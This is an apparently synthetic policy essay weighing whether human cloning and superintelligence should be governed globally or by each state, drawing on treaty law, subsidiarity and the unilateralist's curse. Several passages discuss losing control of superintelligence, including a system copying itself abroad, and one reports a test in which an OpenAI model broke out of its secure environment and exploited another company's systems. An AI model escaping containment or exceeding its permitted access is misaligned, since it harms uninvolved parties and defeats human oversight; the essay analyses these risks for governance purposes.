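# Human cloning and superintelligent machines: should the world decide, or each state?

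## The two technologies and the levels at which they can be governed

Suppose one state licenses a clinic to clone a child, and another licenses a company to build an AI system far more capable than any human. Their neighbours object. The licensing governments answer that every state makes its own laws on medicine and industry. The neighbours reply that some acts concern all of humanity, so no government may permit them on its own.

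Nobody has had to settle either question yet, because there is no substantiated case of a cloned child and superintelligence does not exist. But states have negotiated over human cloning at the United Nations, and researchers, campaigners and at least one leading AI company now want common limits on superintelligence. Whether the world or each state should decide could depend on the technology, so it helps to start with what each one is.

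### Cloning

The usual method of cloning, called somatic cell nuclear transfer, begins with an unfertilized egg and an ordinary body cell, such as a skin cell. A technician replaces the egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all of its genes, with the nucleus of the body cell. If the egg then starts to divide, it grows into an embryo with almost the same genes as the donor of the body cell. The match isn't complete because the egg keeps a few genes of its own outside the nucleus. Scientists used this method in 1996 to make Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell.

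The name depends on what people do with the embryo next. In reproductive cloning, doctors place it in a woman's womb so that she can give birth to a child. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists study the embryo or take stem cells from it without starting a pregnancy, often in the hope of growing tissue that a patient's immune system will not reject. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, notes that these common labels are not scientifically accurate. She also finds that supporters and opponents of reproductive cloning mostly agree that trying it now would be unethical, given the poor success rate in animals and the danger to mother and child.

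They agree much less about research cloning, because it shares every step with reproductive cloning up to the embryo. No sperm fertilizes a cloned embryo, but it reaches the same stage as a fertilized one. Someone who holds that human life begins at fertilization therefore thinks both kinds of cloning reproduce a human being, and that research cloning differs only because scientists then destroy it. A ban on reproductive cloning alone looks perverse from this position, since it forbids the only kind in which the embryo might live. People who give the early embryo a lower moral status see research cloning as a possible route to treatments for diabetes or spinal injury.

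### Superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that is substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The definition requires both breadth and a high level of ability, which people often confuse. Musser distinguishes the two in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) by noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, but it is not a superintelligence because it can only play Go.

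Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, comes in between. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as a system that would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) sets a lower bar, requiring only that a general AI greatly outstrip human cognitive capacities. A machine that outperformed every individual scientist but not a large research institute might meet the second definition but would not meet the first. A treaty that prohibited "superintelligence" without defining it would leave states arguing over whether it covered the systems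 that worried them most.

Genewein and colleagues list several results by AI systems, including a 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up" in a finite time under an outside force. Yet Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person several hours and fail 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI. No one knows how long that will remain true, but Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that some experts expect superintelligence as soon as 2027.

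Lawmakers face a different drafting problem with each technology. Reproductive cloning has a definite moment that a law can prohibit, when a doctor transfers the embryo to the womb. But according to Langlois, most national bans refer to somatic cell nuclear transfer, so they would not cover a newer technique with the same result. Machine capability rises gradually, so lawmakers would have to choose the threshold at which a law on superintelligence applies.

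One answer is a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. Their threshold measures computation rather than capability, and they acknowledge that better algorithms and data make the same amount of computation yield a more capable AI each year.

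### What international law allows by default

Each state is sovereign: it has authority over its own territory, and no world legislature can overrule it. The rules that bind a state come mostly from its own consent, which it gives in treaties or through custom, the long practice that states accept as law.

The leading precedent on what a state may do where no rule exists is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish vessel on the high seas, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. Turkey put the French officer on trial. France argued that Turkey needed a rule giving it the right to do so, while Turkey argued that it only needed the absence of a rule against it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey in 1927 and declined to presume limits on a state's independence. Lawyers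 have since drawn from the case a general presumption that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. The International Court of Justice followed the same approach in its opinion on nuclear weapons, according to *The Framework of Obligation and the Framework of Authorization*, a scholarly chapter on the two cases.

This means the clinic's licence stands until someone can identify a rule against it. Brendan Tobin, who co-wrote a United Nations University report on cloning in 2007, warned in Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences* that without an international prohibition, the International Court of Justice could judge reproductive cloning in certain countries to be legal. The company building superintelligence can rely on the same presumption, unless its work breaches a more general duty, such as the duty not to harm other states.

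The *Lotus* judgment also limits what the neighbours can do. The judges gave states wide freedom to apply their own laws to acts abroad, but held that no state may exercise its power inside another's territory unless a rule permits it. A neighbour could therefore make it a crime for its own citizens to visit the clinic, but could not send police across the border to close it.

Neighbours who want more than this need the other state's consent, which they normally get through a treaty. Under Article 26 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Article 27 prevents a party from using its own law as an excuse for breaking the treaty, so a state that had joined a cloning ban could not plead that its health ministry had issued a valid licence. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a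 third state without that state's consent. A ban ratified by every other country would therefore not bind the clinic's home state if that state had not joined.

The exceptions to Article 34 are narrow. Article 35 still requires consent, since a non-party must accept an obligation expressly and in writing. Under Article 38, a treaty's rule can also bind non-parties by becoming custom, but this is slower. States cannot bind a non-party by unlawfully threatening or using force to make it sign, because Article 52 makes such a treaty void.

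Article 40, on amendments, hardly matters for cloning but could matter a great deal for AI. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind existing parties that decline to join it. States would probably have to lower a compute threshold repeatedly as algorithms improved, and under this default any party that declined a change could keep the old threshold.

### From state discretion to worldwide enforcement

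Between leaving each state alone and imposing one rule on all of them lie several other arrangements, and cloning has examples of most.

**State discretion** means that each state permits, regulates or bans a technology as it sees fit. Research cloning is the obvious example because states disagree about it so deeply. In 2011 a working group of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, called for a binding instrument on reproductive cloning but proposed leaving research cloning to each country, which would go on regulating embryo research according to its own social, historical and religious context.

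States can also independently choose the same policy, which produces **similar national laws**. More than fifty countries had banned reproductive cloning by 2007, according to Live Science, though the United States had not. Each ban is a separate national decision that the country's legislature can reverse without asking the others, so together the bans do not amount to a world rule.

In a **non-binding declaration**, states announce a common position without taking on a legal duty. Examples include UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome, which opposes reproductive cloning, and the UN General Assembly's 2005 declaration on human cloning. Langlois reports from the literature that declarations have the advantage of relying on moral persuasion and being able to address every state, whereas a convention reaches only the states that join.

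A **binding treaty** creates legal duties, but only for the countries that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has a protocol that prohibits the cloning of human beings. Langlois found that 23 of the Council's 47 member states had ratified it by 2017, so it did not bind the other 24.

Neither technology has a **rule enforced on everyone**. Scher and colleagues propose one for superintelligence, a halt that "must extend to all countries" under a coalition led by the United States and China. They argue that competitors would soon catch up if the halt covered fewer countries. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere. They expect most states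 to join willingly once both powers had joined, and propose sanctions and AI chip controls against those that did not.

### Deciding, binding and enforcing

These arrangements differ in who decides, whom the decision binds and who enforces it, so a single scale from less global to more global does not capture all their differences.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Whom the decision binds | Who enforces it |
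|---|---|---|---|
| State discretion | Each state | People and companies under its law | That state |
| Similar national laws | Each state, in parallel with others | People and companies under each law | Each state at home |
| Non-binding declaration | The states that vote on it | Nobody, in law | Nobody |
| Treaty among parties | The states that negotiate and join it | The parties | Each party at home, plus any body the treaty creates |
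| Rule enforced on everyone | All states, or only a powerful few | All states in practice, whether or not they consented | States or a body able to act against those that refuse |

The number of states that take part in a decision does not determine how many it affects. Every member of the General Assembly may vote on a declaration that then binds none of them. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, propose restrictions that would reach every country, with an executive council that would start with only two members, the United States and China. Whether a rule binds a state is also separate from whether it is enforced. A state can break a treaty without penalty, and sanctions can push a state into obeying a rule it never accepted.

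A binding global decision also need not be a ban. When UNESCO's bioethics committees discussed cloning in October 2010, Langlois observed some developing countries asking for a convention, though not necessarily one that prohibited anything. States are already free to do whatever no rule forbids, but a treaty that permitted reproductive cloning would still change their neighbours' position. Neighbours that had agreed that any party may license a clinic could hardly claim that the licence wronged them. In return for agreeing, they could insist on conditions, such as safety standards or full legal rights for the child. A single treaty could also prohibit one kind of cloning and permit another. According to the 2007 United Nations University report, the option with the best political chances was a binding ban on reproductive cloning that left states free to allow research cloning under strict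 control.

Proposals for governing superintelligence so far tend to combine a restriction with terms for lifting it. Scher and colleagues recount that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on its development. The proposed ban is a moratorium because it would last only until scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and keep control, and the public strongly supported going ahead.

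In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but no general ban. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach, as Constantin pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They also put the proposal to AI companies, so no state would be obliged to follow it even if every leading company accepted it.

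## The case for leaving the choice to each state

Under the *Lotus* presumption, a state may license a cloning clinic today, but whether it should be free to do so is a separate question. Defenders of state discretion can appeal to self-determination, subsidiarity, the value of experiment and individual liberty. Each argument depends on premises that may hold for one technology and fail for another, so it helps to test all four on the same three states: one that permits research cloning, one that permits reproductive cloning for infertile couples, and one that lets a company build superintelligence.

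### Self-determination

People disagree about when human life gains moral protection, what makes a family and how much risk is worth taking, even after hearing the same evidence. A people is entitled to run its common life by its own answers, and other peoples can still live by theirs when it does. If all of this is true, a world rule would force some peoples to live by foreigners' ethics without making anyone else freer.

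Research cloning fits this argument well. In the General Assembly's 2005 debate on cloning, according to the United Nations (2005) summary, Nigeria's representative called it an inconceivable paradox to sacrifice one life to serve another, while South Africa's representative thought research cloning protected human life. They differed over the embryo's moral status, which no laboratory result will settle.

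The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar disagreement in *Parrillo v. Italy* (2015). An Italian woman wanted to donate embryos from her fertility treatment to research, which Italian law forbade. The judges found no European consensus. Of the forty states they had information on, seventeen allowed research on human embryonic cell lines, while four expressly prohibited any research on embryonic cells. Partly for that reason, the judges gave Italy a wide "margin of appreciation", the latitude the Court leaves to national authorities, and upheld the ban by sixteen votes to one.

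The judgment gives only limited support to the first of the three states, because Italy wanted to be stricter than its neighbours. The Court noted that the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on biomedicine, lets its parties give more protection than it requires. But the same treaty bans creating human embryos for research, so a state that permits research cloning needs the freedom to give less protection than the treaty requires.

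Someone who thinks the embryo is a human being will object that governments once disagreed about slavery too, and that did not make slavery a local matter. Judge Dedov, in an opinion attached to the European Court of Human Rights judgment, was not convinced that a lack of consensus should hold the Court back on the embryo's right to life. A defender of state discretion can reply that a world assembly has no better way than a national parliament to find out what an embryo is, so a world vote would only bind the losing side in every country.

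That reply applies only where governments really disagree, and they have hardly disagreed about reproductive cloning. Singapore voted against the 2005 declaration because it covered all cloning, but its representative said that countries were still unanimous in wanting to ban reproductive cloning. The state that wants to help infertile couples can therefore point to few governments that share its view. More might do so if cloning became safe, since India, for example, opposed it because of doubts about its safety and success as well as on ethical grounds.

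The argument fails for superintelligence for a different reason. If a superintelligent system can act across borders, a state that accepts some chance of losing control of it also exposes its neighbours to that risk. Peoples disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but more cautious neighbours could not keep to their own limit.

### Subsidiarity

Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to handle them. In *Subsidiarity*, the philosopher Andreas Follesdal describes it as a rebuttable presumption in favour of the more local unit, so whoever wants to centralise a task must show that the central body would achieve certain objectives more efficiently or effectively. The European Union's treaty, as quoted in the IEA's *Subsidiarity needs to take its rightful place at the EU*, lets the Union act only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective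 themselves and the Union can achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action".

Evidence to meet that test could come from four problems that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as harder for countries to address without strong international coordination: harms that cross borders, firms that relocate to escape strict rules, countries with too little capacity to regulate, and incompatible national standards. The report is about AI, but the list also applies to cloning.

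In *Gene Regime*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002) reported that most German pharmaceutical and biotech companies had moved their laboratories to Britain, the United States and other less restrictive countries. This justifies a world rule on research cloning only if Germany wants to stop people destroying embryos everywhere, since German law is enough to stop them on German soil. Italy seems to have wanted only to stop it at home, because its researchers used cell lines from embryos that others had destroyed abroad, and the judges in *Parrillo* accepted the distinction.

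A neighbour of the state with the fertility clinic is in much the same position. It can forbid its own citizens to use the clinic. A few couples will go anyway, but the cloned children they bring home will not endanger anyone else. The neighbour cannot protect a child conceived in the foreign clinic from the dangers of the procedure. If it thinks that every child everywhere is its concern, it has a reason to want the decision made internationally.

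A state acting alone may be unable to keep even its own population safe from superintelligence. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the United States produced 64.5% of notable AI models in 2024 and China 24.2%. A ban on development in almost any other country would therefore restrict very little, and it would not protect that country from a dangerous system built abroad. If such a system could cause a catastrophe across borders, its scale and effects would be enough to overturn the presumption that each state should decide for itself.

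The case for leaving the choice to each state may still hold for parts of AI policy. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) stresses that international cooperation is complex and costly and that many AI issues do not need it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even where states must coordinate, they do not need identical regulation, as long as they attend to the gaps that cross-border development and use create. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) leaves states less room, as it suggests basic safety standards for all markets in which AI agents trade with each other, so that agents with harmful aims have no safe haven.

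The legal scholar Da Silva doubts that subsidiarity is useful at all for deciding who should hold a power, since it gives no guidance on many subjects. The example of the German laboratories supports his doubt, because the same principle gave different answers when the objective changed. Follesdal concedes that subsidiarity helps only once people have settled the ultimate objectives. He also finds the versions that serve individuals more convincing than those that shield states from interference, but thinks the versions that serve individuals give weaker support for local control.

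That leaves the burden of proof, which matters most when evidence is thin. A presumption in favour of the state seems reasonable for cloning, because states can wait for evidence and act on it later. Waiting is more dangerous with advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed. The presumption resolves this dilemma in favour of waiting, regardless of the stakes.

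### Experiment

In the 1920s Oklahoma required ice sellers to hold a licence, and it refused licences where existing suppliers met the need. The US Supreme Court blocked the law in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that a single state may serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

The same reasoning applies between countries. Nobody knows in advance which law will work best. If states choose differently, they can compare results and copy the successes, and a state that chose badly can change its law. If a worldwide ban were a mistake, there would be no state with a different law to compare results with. For example, if research cloning would have led to a treatment for diabetes, nobody would have the treatment or know that the ban had prevented it.

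American states have tried different laws on cloning. An older survey, The New Atlantis' *Appendix* on state laws, counted seven states that clearly prohibited both reproductive and research cloning, and ten that prohibited reproductive cloning while permitting research cloning. California protected research cloning in its constitution and funded it through a state agency. Alabama had no law against either kind.

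Comparisons between states are rough because states differ in more than their cloning laws. California is richer than South Dakota and has more laboratories, so a discovery in only one of them would prove little about the effect of those laws. Still, a rough comparison is better than none, and a state that regrets permitting research cloning can close the laboratories. Someone who regards the embryos as human beings will object that closing the laboratories is too late for the embryos already destroyed.

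A trial of reproductive cloning would be harder to defend, because its subjects would include a child who cannot consent. It would also be slow. *The Deconstruction of Death*, an essay on the politics of biotechnology in The National Interest, estimates that ruling out late side effects in genetically modified people would take sixty years or more of monitoring, and cloned people would present a similar difficulty. But the physical harm would be limited to the people in the trial, and the state could stop after the first bad result. Fukuyama worried that acceptance would spread from cloning to other practices. He called cloning an "opening wedge" for designer babies, because a society that accepts cloning will find it harder to oppose them, but other countries could still refuse both.

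None of this carries over to a trial of superintelligence. Brandeis defended experiments that put nobody outside the state at risk. People learn from an experiment when they can stop it, its effects stay local, and somebody outside is left to compare the results. If a superintelligent system escaped its developers' control and copied itself to computers in other countries, those countries would become part of the trial too, and perhaps nobody could end it. People disagree about how likely this is. But a state cannot defend the trial as a way to learn from mistakes if one possible mistake would leave nobody able to correct it.

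The argument that states should be free to experiment fails where developers might be unable to contain or shut down what they build, but it is still a good one for most other AI policy. States can try different rules on liability, testing or incident reporting, and the *International AI Safety Report* counts the loss of such experimentation among the costs of international coordination.

A defender of the third state could answer that a mistaken ban on superintelligence would also go unnoticed, and that people would die of diseases superintelligence might have cured. That harm would be serious, and it is a reason to prefer a moratorium to a permanent ban and to continue research on weaker systems that people can switch off. States can end a mistaken moratorium, although too late for some patients, but they might be unable to end a failed trial of superintelligence.

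### Liberty

Suppose a husband produces no sperm and he and his wife do not want a donor. Cloning might one day give them a child genetically related to one of them. If having children is a protected freedom, their government needs a strong reason to stop them, and a majority's disapproval is not strong enough. A world majority appears to have even less claim to stop them. The couple can vote against their own legislators, sue their government and campaign among people who live under the same law, but they have no such power over delegates from a hundred other countries.

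But a right of this kind also holds against the couple's own state, so anyone who accepts it should object to national bans as well as a worldwide one. The natural conclusion would be a binding global rule that permits reproductive cloning, which would leave states no choice. Liberty and state experiments can conflict in the same way. Oklahoma lost its ice case because the Supreme Court sided with Ernest Liebmann, who claimed a constitutional freedom to enter the ice business.

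The best reply is that, as long as laws differ, a couple turned away by one state can travel to another, whereas a worldwide ban would close every clinic. *ART Innovations*, a paper on assisted reproduction, objects that varied laws have widened the gap between people who can afford "fertility travels" and people who cannot, and it calls for more harmonised rules. The complaint is fair, but harmonising on a ban would not help the couples who cannot afford to travel.

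On the reasoning in *Parrillo*, the infertile couple start with a stronger claim to protection than a scientist who wants to clone embryos for research. The judges observed that a state usually has less latitude where a particularly important part of a person's existence or identity is at stake. They stressed that the case did not concern prospective parenthood, and that donating embryos to research was not a core right.

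The danger to the child counts against the couple's claim. Some philosophers answer that this particular child could not have existed without cloning, so the parents have made the child worse off only if its life is not worth living. Even if they are right, it does not follow that a doctor must attempt a procedure that usually fails in animals. The liberty argument would be much stronger if cloning became as safe as ordinary fertility treatment.

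The case for leaving the choice to each state is weakest for superintelligence. Freedom of research gives a company good protection for studying a question and publishing the answer, but building a machine that might harm people who never agreed to the risk is a different kind of act. Foreigners who object to it would be among the people at risk, so they are not interfering in somebody else's family life, as they might be with cloning.

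### Fukuyama's case for national rules first

Fukuyama wrote *Gene Regime* while serving on President George W. Bush's bioethics council. He wanted governments to ban reproductive cloning outright and to regulate most other human biotechnology with more nuance. He also held that regulation "cannot work in a globalized world unless it is global in scope", but he thought no existing body could provide such regulation.

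The World Trade Organization (WTO) was the only global body with jurisdiction over biotechnology. Under its rules, a country may depart from international food safety standards only if its own standards are "science-based". That test makes little sense for national laws on cloning, which rest largely on ethics, and Fukuyama wondered whether the WTO would dare to call a ban on importing cloned embryos a barrier to trade and strike it down. He did not trust the biotechnology industry to regulate itself either. Self-regulation tends to work where an industry does little harm to society, the issues are technical and companies have strong reasons to police themselves, and he thought biotechnology met none of these conditions.

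He also expected little from a cloning ban sponsored by the United Nations. He thought it might influence some smaller countries, but the United States and other large countries with biotechnology interests would first have to decide for themselves. Most countries did not yet have national institutions capable of making such decisions. He wrote that the international community could talk about harmonisation "only after there is something to harmonize".

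Fukuyama drew his evidence from the rules on medical experiments. The Nuremberg Code, which followed the discovery of Nazi experiments on prisoners, required the subject's consent. It came before most national rules but had little effect on what doctors in other countries did. The United States adopted strong protections in 1974, after a series of scandals at home. In one, researchers at Tuskegee had observed 399 poor black men with syphilis over forty years without telling them they had the disease. Fukuyama concluded that countries should write and test their own rules first, then use ordinary diplomacy to bring them together, possibly without any new international organisation.

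State discretion was therefore only a stage in his plan. For cloning, that stage went fairly well. He counted 24 countries with bans on reproductive cloning in November 2001, and the number more than doubled within six years, even without the American federal ban he considered so important. He could also be patient with countries that held out. He thought an American cloning ban would be worth having even if Americans went abroad for the procedure, just as a law against murder is worth having although murders still happen.

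Some writers on AI now recommend a similar order. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises the United States to concentrate on domestic governance that other countries could adopt when there is a chance to cooperate. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) calls binding global coordination unrealistic while states distrust each other, and suggests starting with arrangements such as those between the United States and Britain, then including more states as trust grows.

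States may well be willing to act only in this order, but it takes time and lets some work escape the rules. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Fukuyama himself distinguished nuclear technology from biotechnology because the destructive potential of nuclear technology was clear at once and governments controlled it tightly from the outset. If superintelligence is dangerous in the way its critics fear, it belongs in the same category as nuclear technology, and national rules would have to converge before any state finished building it.

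## When one state's permission puts every other state at risk

A country that wants to stop work in a foreign laboratory needs a better reason than disapproval. The best one is danger to its own people. As an argument for a global rule, this has four premises:

1. The harm crosses borders, so a state suffers it even after banning the technology at home.
2. Nobody can undo the harm afterwards.
3. One permitting state is enough to cause it.
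4. Competition pushes states to permit the technology even if most of them would rather not.

If all four are true, the most optimistic state decides for everybody when each state is left to choose. If any is false, a milder arrangement may be enough. For example, neighbours can sue over a polluted river because the polluter can pay to clean it, and a state under no pressure to compete may hold back without a treaty.

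### Harm that crosses borders

Couples who go abroad to have a cloned child thwart their country's aim if it wants no clones among its citizens, but they don't endanger anyone else there. The country may have to pay for the care of a sick mother or baby, as it may after other fertility treatments abroad.

Cloning would reduce the diversity of the human gene pool, as some people fear, only if it became a common way to have children, which would take decades and be easy to notice. The world has well over a hundred million births a year, so even thousands of clones would have almost no effect, and each would carry genes that somebody else already has.

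*The Transhuman Security Dilemma* (McIntosh, 2010) quotes George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, who predicted that genetically altered people and ordinary people would see each other as threats until one group enslaved or slaughtered the other. They therefore called species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction. Such a conflict would cross borders, but the prediction is about people with new abilities, which a clone of an ordinary person would not have. The prediction would apply to cloning only if laboratories combined it with genetic enhancement.

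Superintelligence could harm foreigners even if its makers kept control of it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers for a country that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the technology altogether. War could start because governments can count a rival's missiles and planes but have no reliable way to measure its AI, so both sides might expect to win. A government might also strike first because it fears that its rival's AI will soon be able to find its nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could reliably find them, because countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues answer that even a mistaken fear could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis.

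Losing control would be worse, because the harm would reach countries that had stayed out of the contest. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course at Stanford on the social and economic impact of AI, thinks people exaggerate this danger. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, he argues that computers have no goals beyond their instructions and that self-improvement runs into limits. For example, a programmer can keep making a browser faster, but it will never fetch a page before the user asks for it. To support his claim about goals, he cites a test in which an OpenAI model broke out of its supposedly secure environment and exploited flaws in the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The model then finished its assigned task and reported the results.

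The example does not help Kaplan much, because the model had no wish to be free but still broke into a company that had not consented. OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards and told it to attempt advanced attacks, so he can fairly blame people rather than the machine. But a neighbouring state suffers the same harm whether a program or its owner is at fault. Kaplan is right that self-improvement must have a limit, but nobody knows whether that limit is just above human ability or far beyond it.

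### Harm that nobody can undo

A cloned child is a person, so nobody could or should undo the birth, and an injury from the procedure may last for life. But the decision stays reversible for the rest of the world, since the state can still close the clinic.

Some mistakes keep causing harm without any further action by the people who made them. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Changing the law on rabbits afterwards would not have restored the land.

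Superintelligence resembles the rabbits more than the clone, because software can copy itself. Even so, most harm from AI might be repairable. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive economic upheaval, engineered viruses and even police states with total surveillance, but not a system capable enough to take power from people permanently. If such a system seems impossible, AI should be treated as an ordinary dangerous technology, which states can regulate and correct as they go. But anyone who gives it even a modest probability has a reason to act before one is built, because no one could correct the mistake later.

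### Total effort, best single effort and weakest link

One clinic is enough to produce a cloned child, and one company might be enough to produce a superintelligence. Whether this defeats the other states' efforts depends on what they were trying to achieve. The economist Scott Barrett offers a useful way to think about this in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), which sorts global public goods by how countries supply them. A global public good benefits every country, including those that did nothing to provide it.

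Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the **total effort** of all countries. A tonne of emissions does the same damage wherever it comes from, so every country's cuts help. If a few countries refuse, the benefit is smaller but not lost.

A vaccine depends on the **best single effort**. American researchers developed the polio vaccines for American patients, and then the whole world used them.

Eradicating a disease depends on the **weakest link**. As long as smallpox survived in one country, it threatened all of them.

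Both technologies involve several goals, which belong to different types:

| Goal | What it depends on | What one permitting state can do |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment from research cloning | Best single effort | Supply it to everyone |
| Fewer children harmed by reproductive cloning | Total effort | Reduce the benefit of other states' bans |
| No cloned child anywhere | Weakest link | Defeat the goal |
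| A method for keeping superintelligence under control | Best single effort | Discover it for everyone |
| No uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere | Weakest link, among states able to build one | Defeat the goal |

Research cloning can reasonably be left to each state, since if one country finds a treatment, the others can use it or refuse it. So can reproductive cloning, unless the goal is that no cloned child exists anywhere. Most of the reasons for banning reproductive cloning concern the safety of children, and each national ban protects some children even if a clinic stays open elsewhere.

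Superintelligence is harder because finding a safe method doesn't ensure general restraint. A single laboratory could discover how to build a superintelligence safely and publish the method, but even its most careless competitor would have to use it for everyone to be safe.

States have sometimes managed to supply a weakest-link good. By Barrett's figures, eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million more than controlling it would have, and it has been worth about $1.35 billion a year. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, because it could then stop vaccinating. Barrett (2016) finds in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* that states fairly easily solve coordination problems, in which each wants to do what the others are doing. They struggle much more to enforce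 cooperation against their own interests. Even with these incentives, the smallpox campaign nearly failed, partly because some poor countries could not afford their share.

The last state able to build superintelligence might be in the opposite position. Once all the others had stopped, it would have no competitors and could gain enormously by continuing. Whether it would want to continue would depend on how dangerous it thought the technology was.

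### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful, well-meaning state can go wrong. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty nations that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. All twenty care only about the common good and study the question honestly. Nineteen decide against it, but one concludes that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, so the temperature falls for everyone.

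The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a risky step to be taken too often when any one of many actors can take it alone. Bostrom and colleagues model each actor's estimate of a project's value as the true value plus a random error. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, so the average tends to be about right. But the actor with the highest estimate decides whether the project goes ahead, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

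Suppose a project is in fact harmful, and each state has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial. Then each state gets it right with probability 1 − p. If the states err independently, all N of them get it right with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 5%, so that each capable state has a 5% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five such states and 64% with twenty, even though no state has become less careful.

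National laws do not remove the curse, because the nation with the most favourable view of the project is the most likely to allow it. In theory each state could correct for this by asking what it should believe if its estimate of the project's value were the highest of all, and going ahead only if that estimate were very favourable. In one version of the model, with four actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is one standard deviation above zero. This would require a government to distrust its experts most when they were most enthusiastic, which few governments are likely to do.

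In theory, a majority vote works much better than letting each state decide for itself. If five states each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least three make the same mistake is about 0.1%, compared with a 23% chance that at least one does. This is a good argument for deciding together, but it depends heavily on the states' errors being independent.

States' judgements are probably not independent, because governments read the same studies, talk to the same companies and copy one another. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes a population in which 90% take their opinions from one guru. Their agreement is worth no more than the guru's own judgement. Suppose the evidence is misleading one time in ten, and that each state has a 50% chance of going ahead when it is and no chance otherwise. Each state then errs 5% of the time,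 but the chance that at least one of them errs is about 10%, whether there are five states or twenty.

Correlation therefore weakens the case for a global rule, because extra states add less danger than the formula implies and a world vote is likely to repeat the mistake individual states would have made. Some danger remains, since governments with the same evidence about superintelligence may still differ in how much risk they accept or how badly they want to win.

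Requiring every state to agree would stop one overly optimistic state from going ahead alone, but it would also let one mistaken state block everyone. If each state has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a good proposal, five states with a veto will block it 23% of the time and twenty will block it 64% of the time. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have this veto power, though Bostrom and colleagues note that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest error.

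If states must decide unanimously, one mistaken government can keep a dangerous technology legal by blocking a ban, or keep a cure from everybody by blocking a licence. A qualified majority would make both errors less likely.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by acting against prevailing opinion, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that society already punishes dissent too much. Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone action may have benefited humanity on balance. When most unilateral acts had local effects, the world could keep the good ones and recover from the bad, but a good average offers little protection against a single mistake from which the world cannot recover.

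Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the model but thinks existing institutions manage the problem in most fields. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug can pass it on despite doubts about its side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. He expects the curse to cause harm where society has no such protection: rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He put future AI, but not the AI of 2016, in all three groups.

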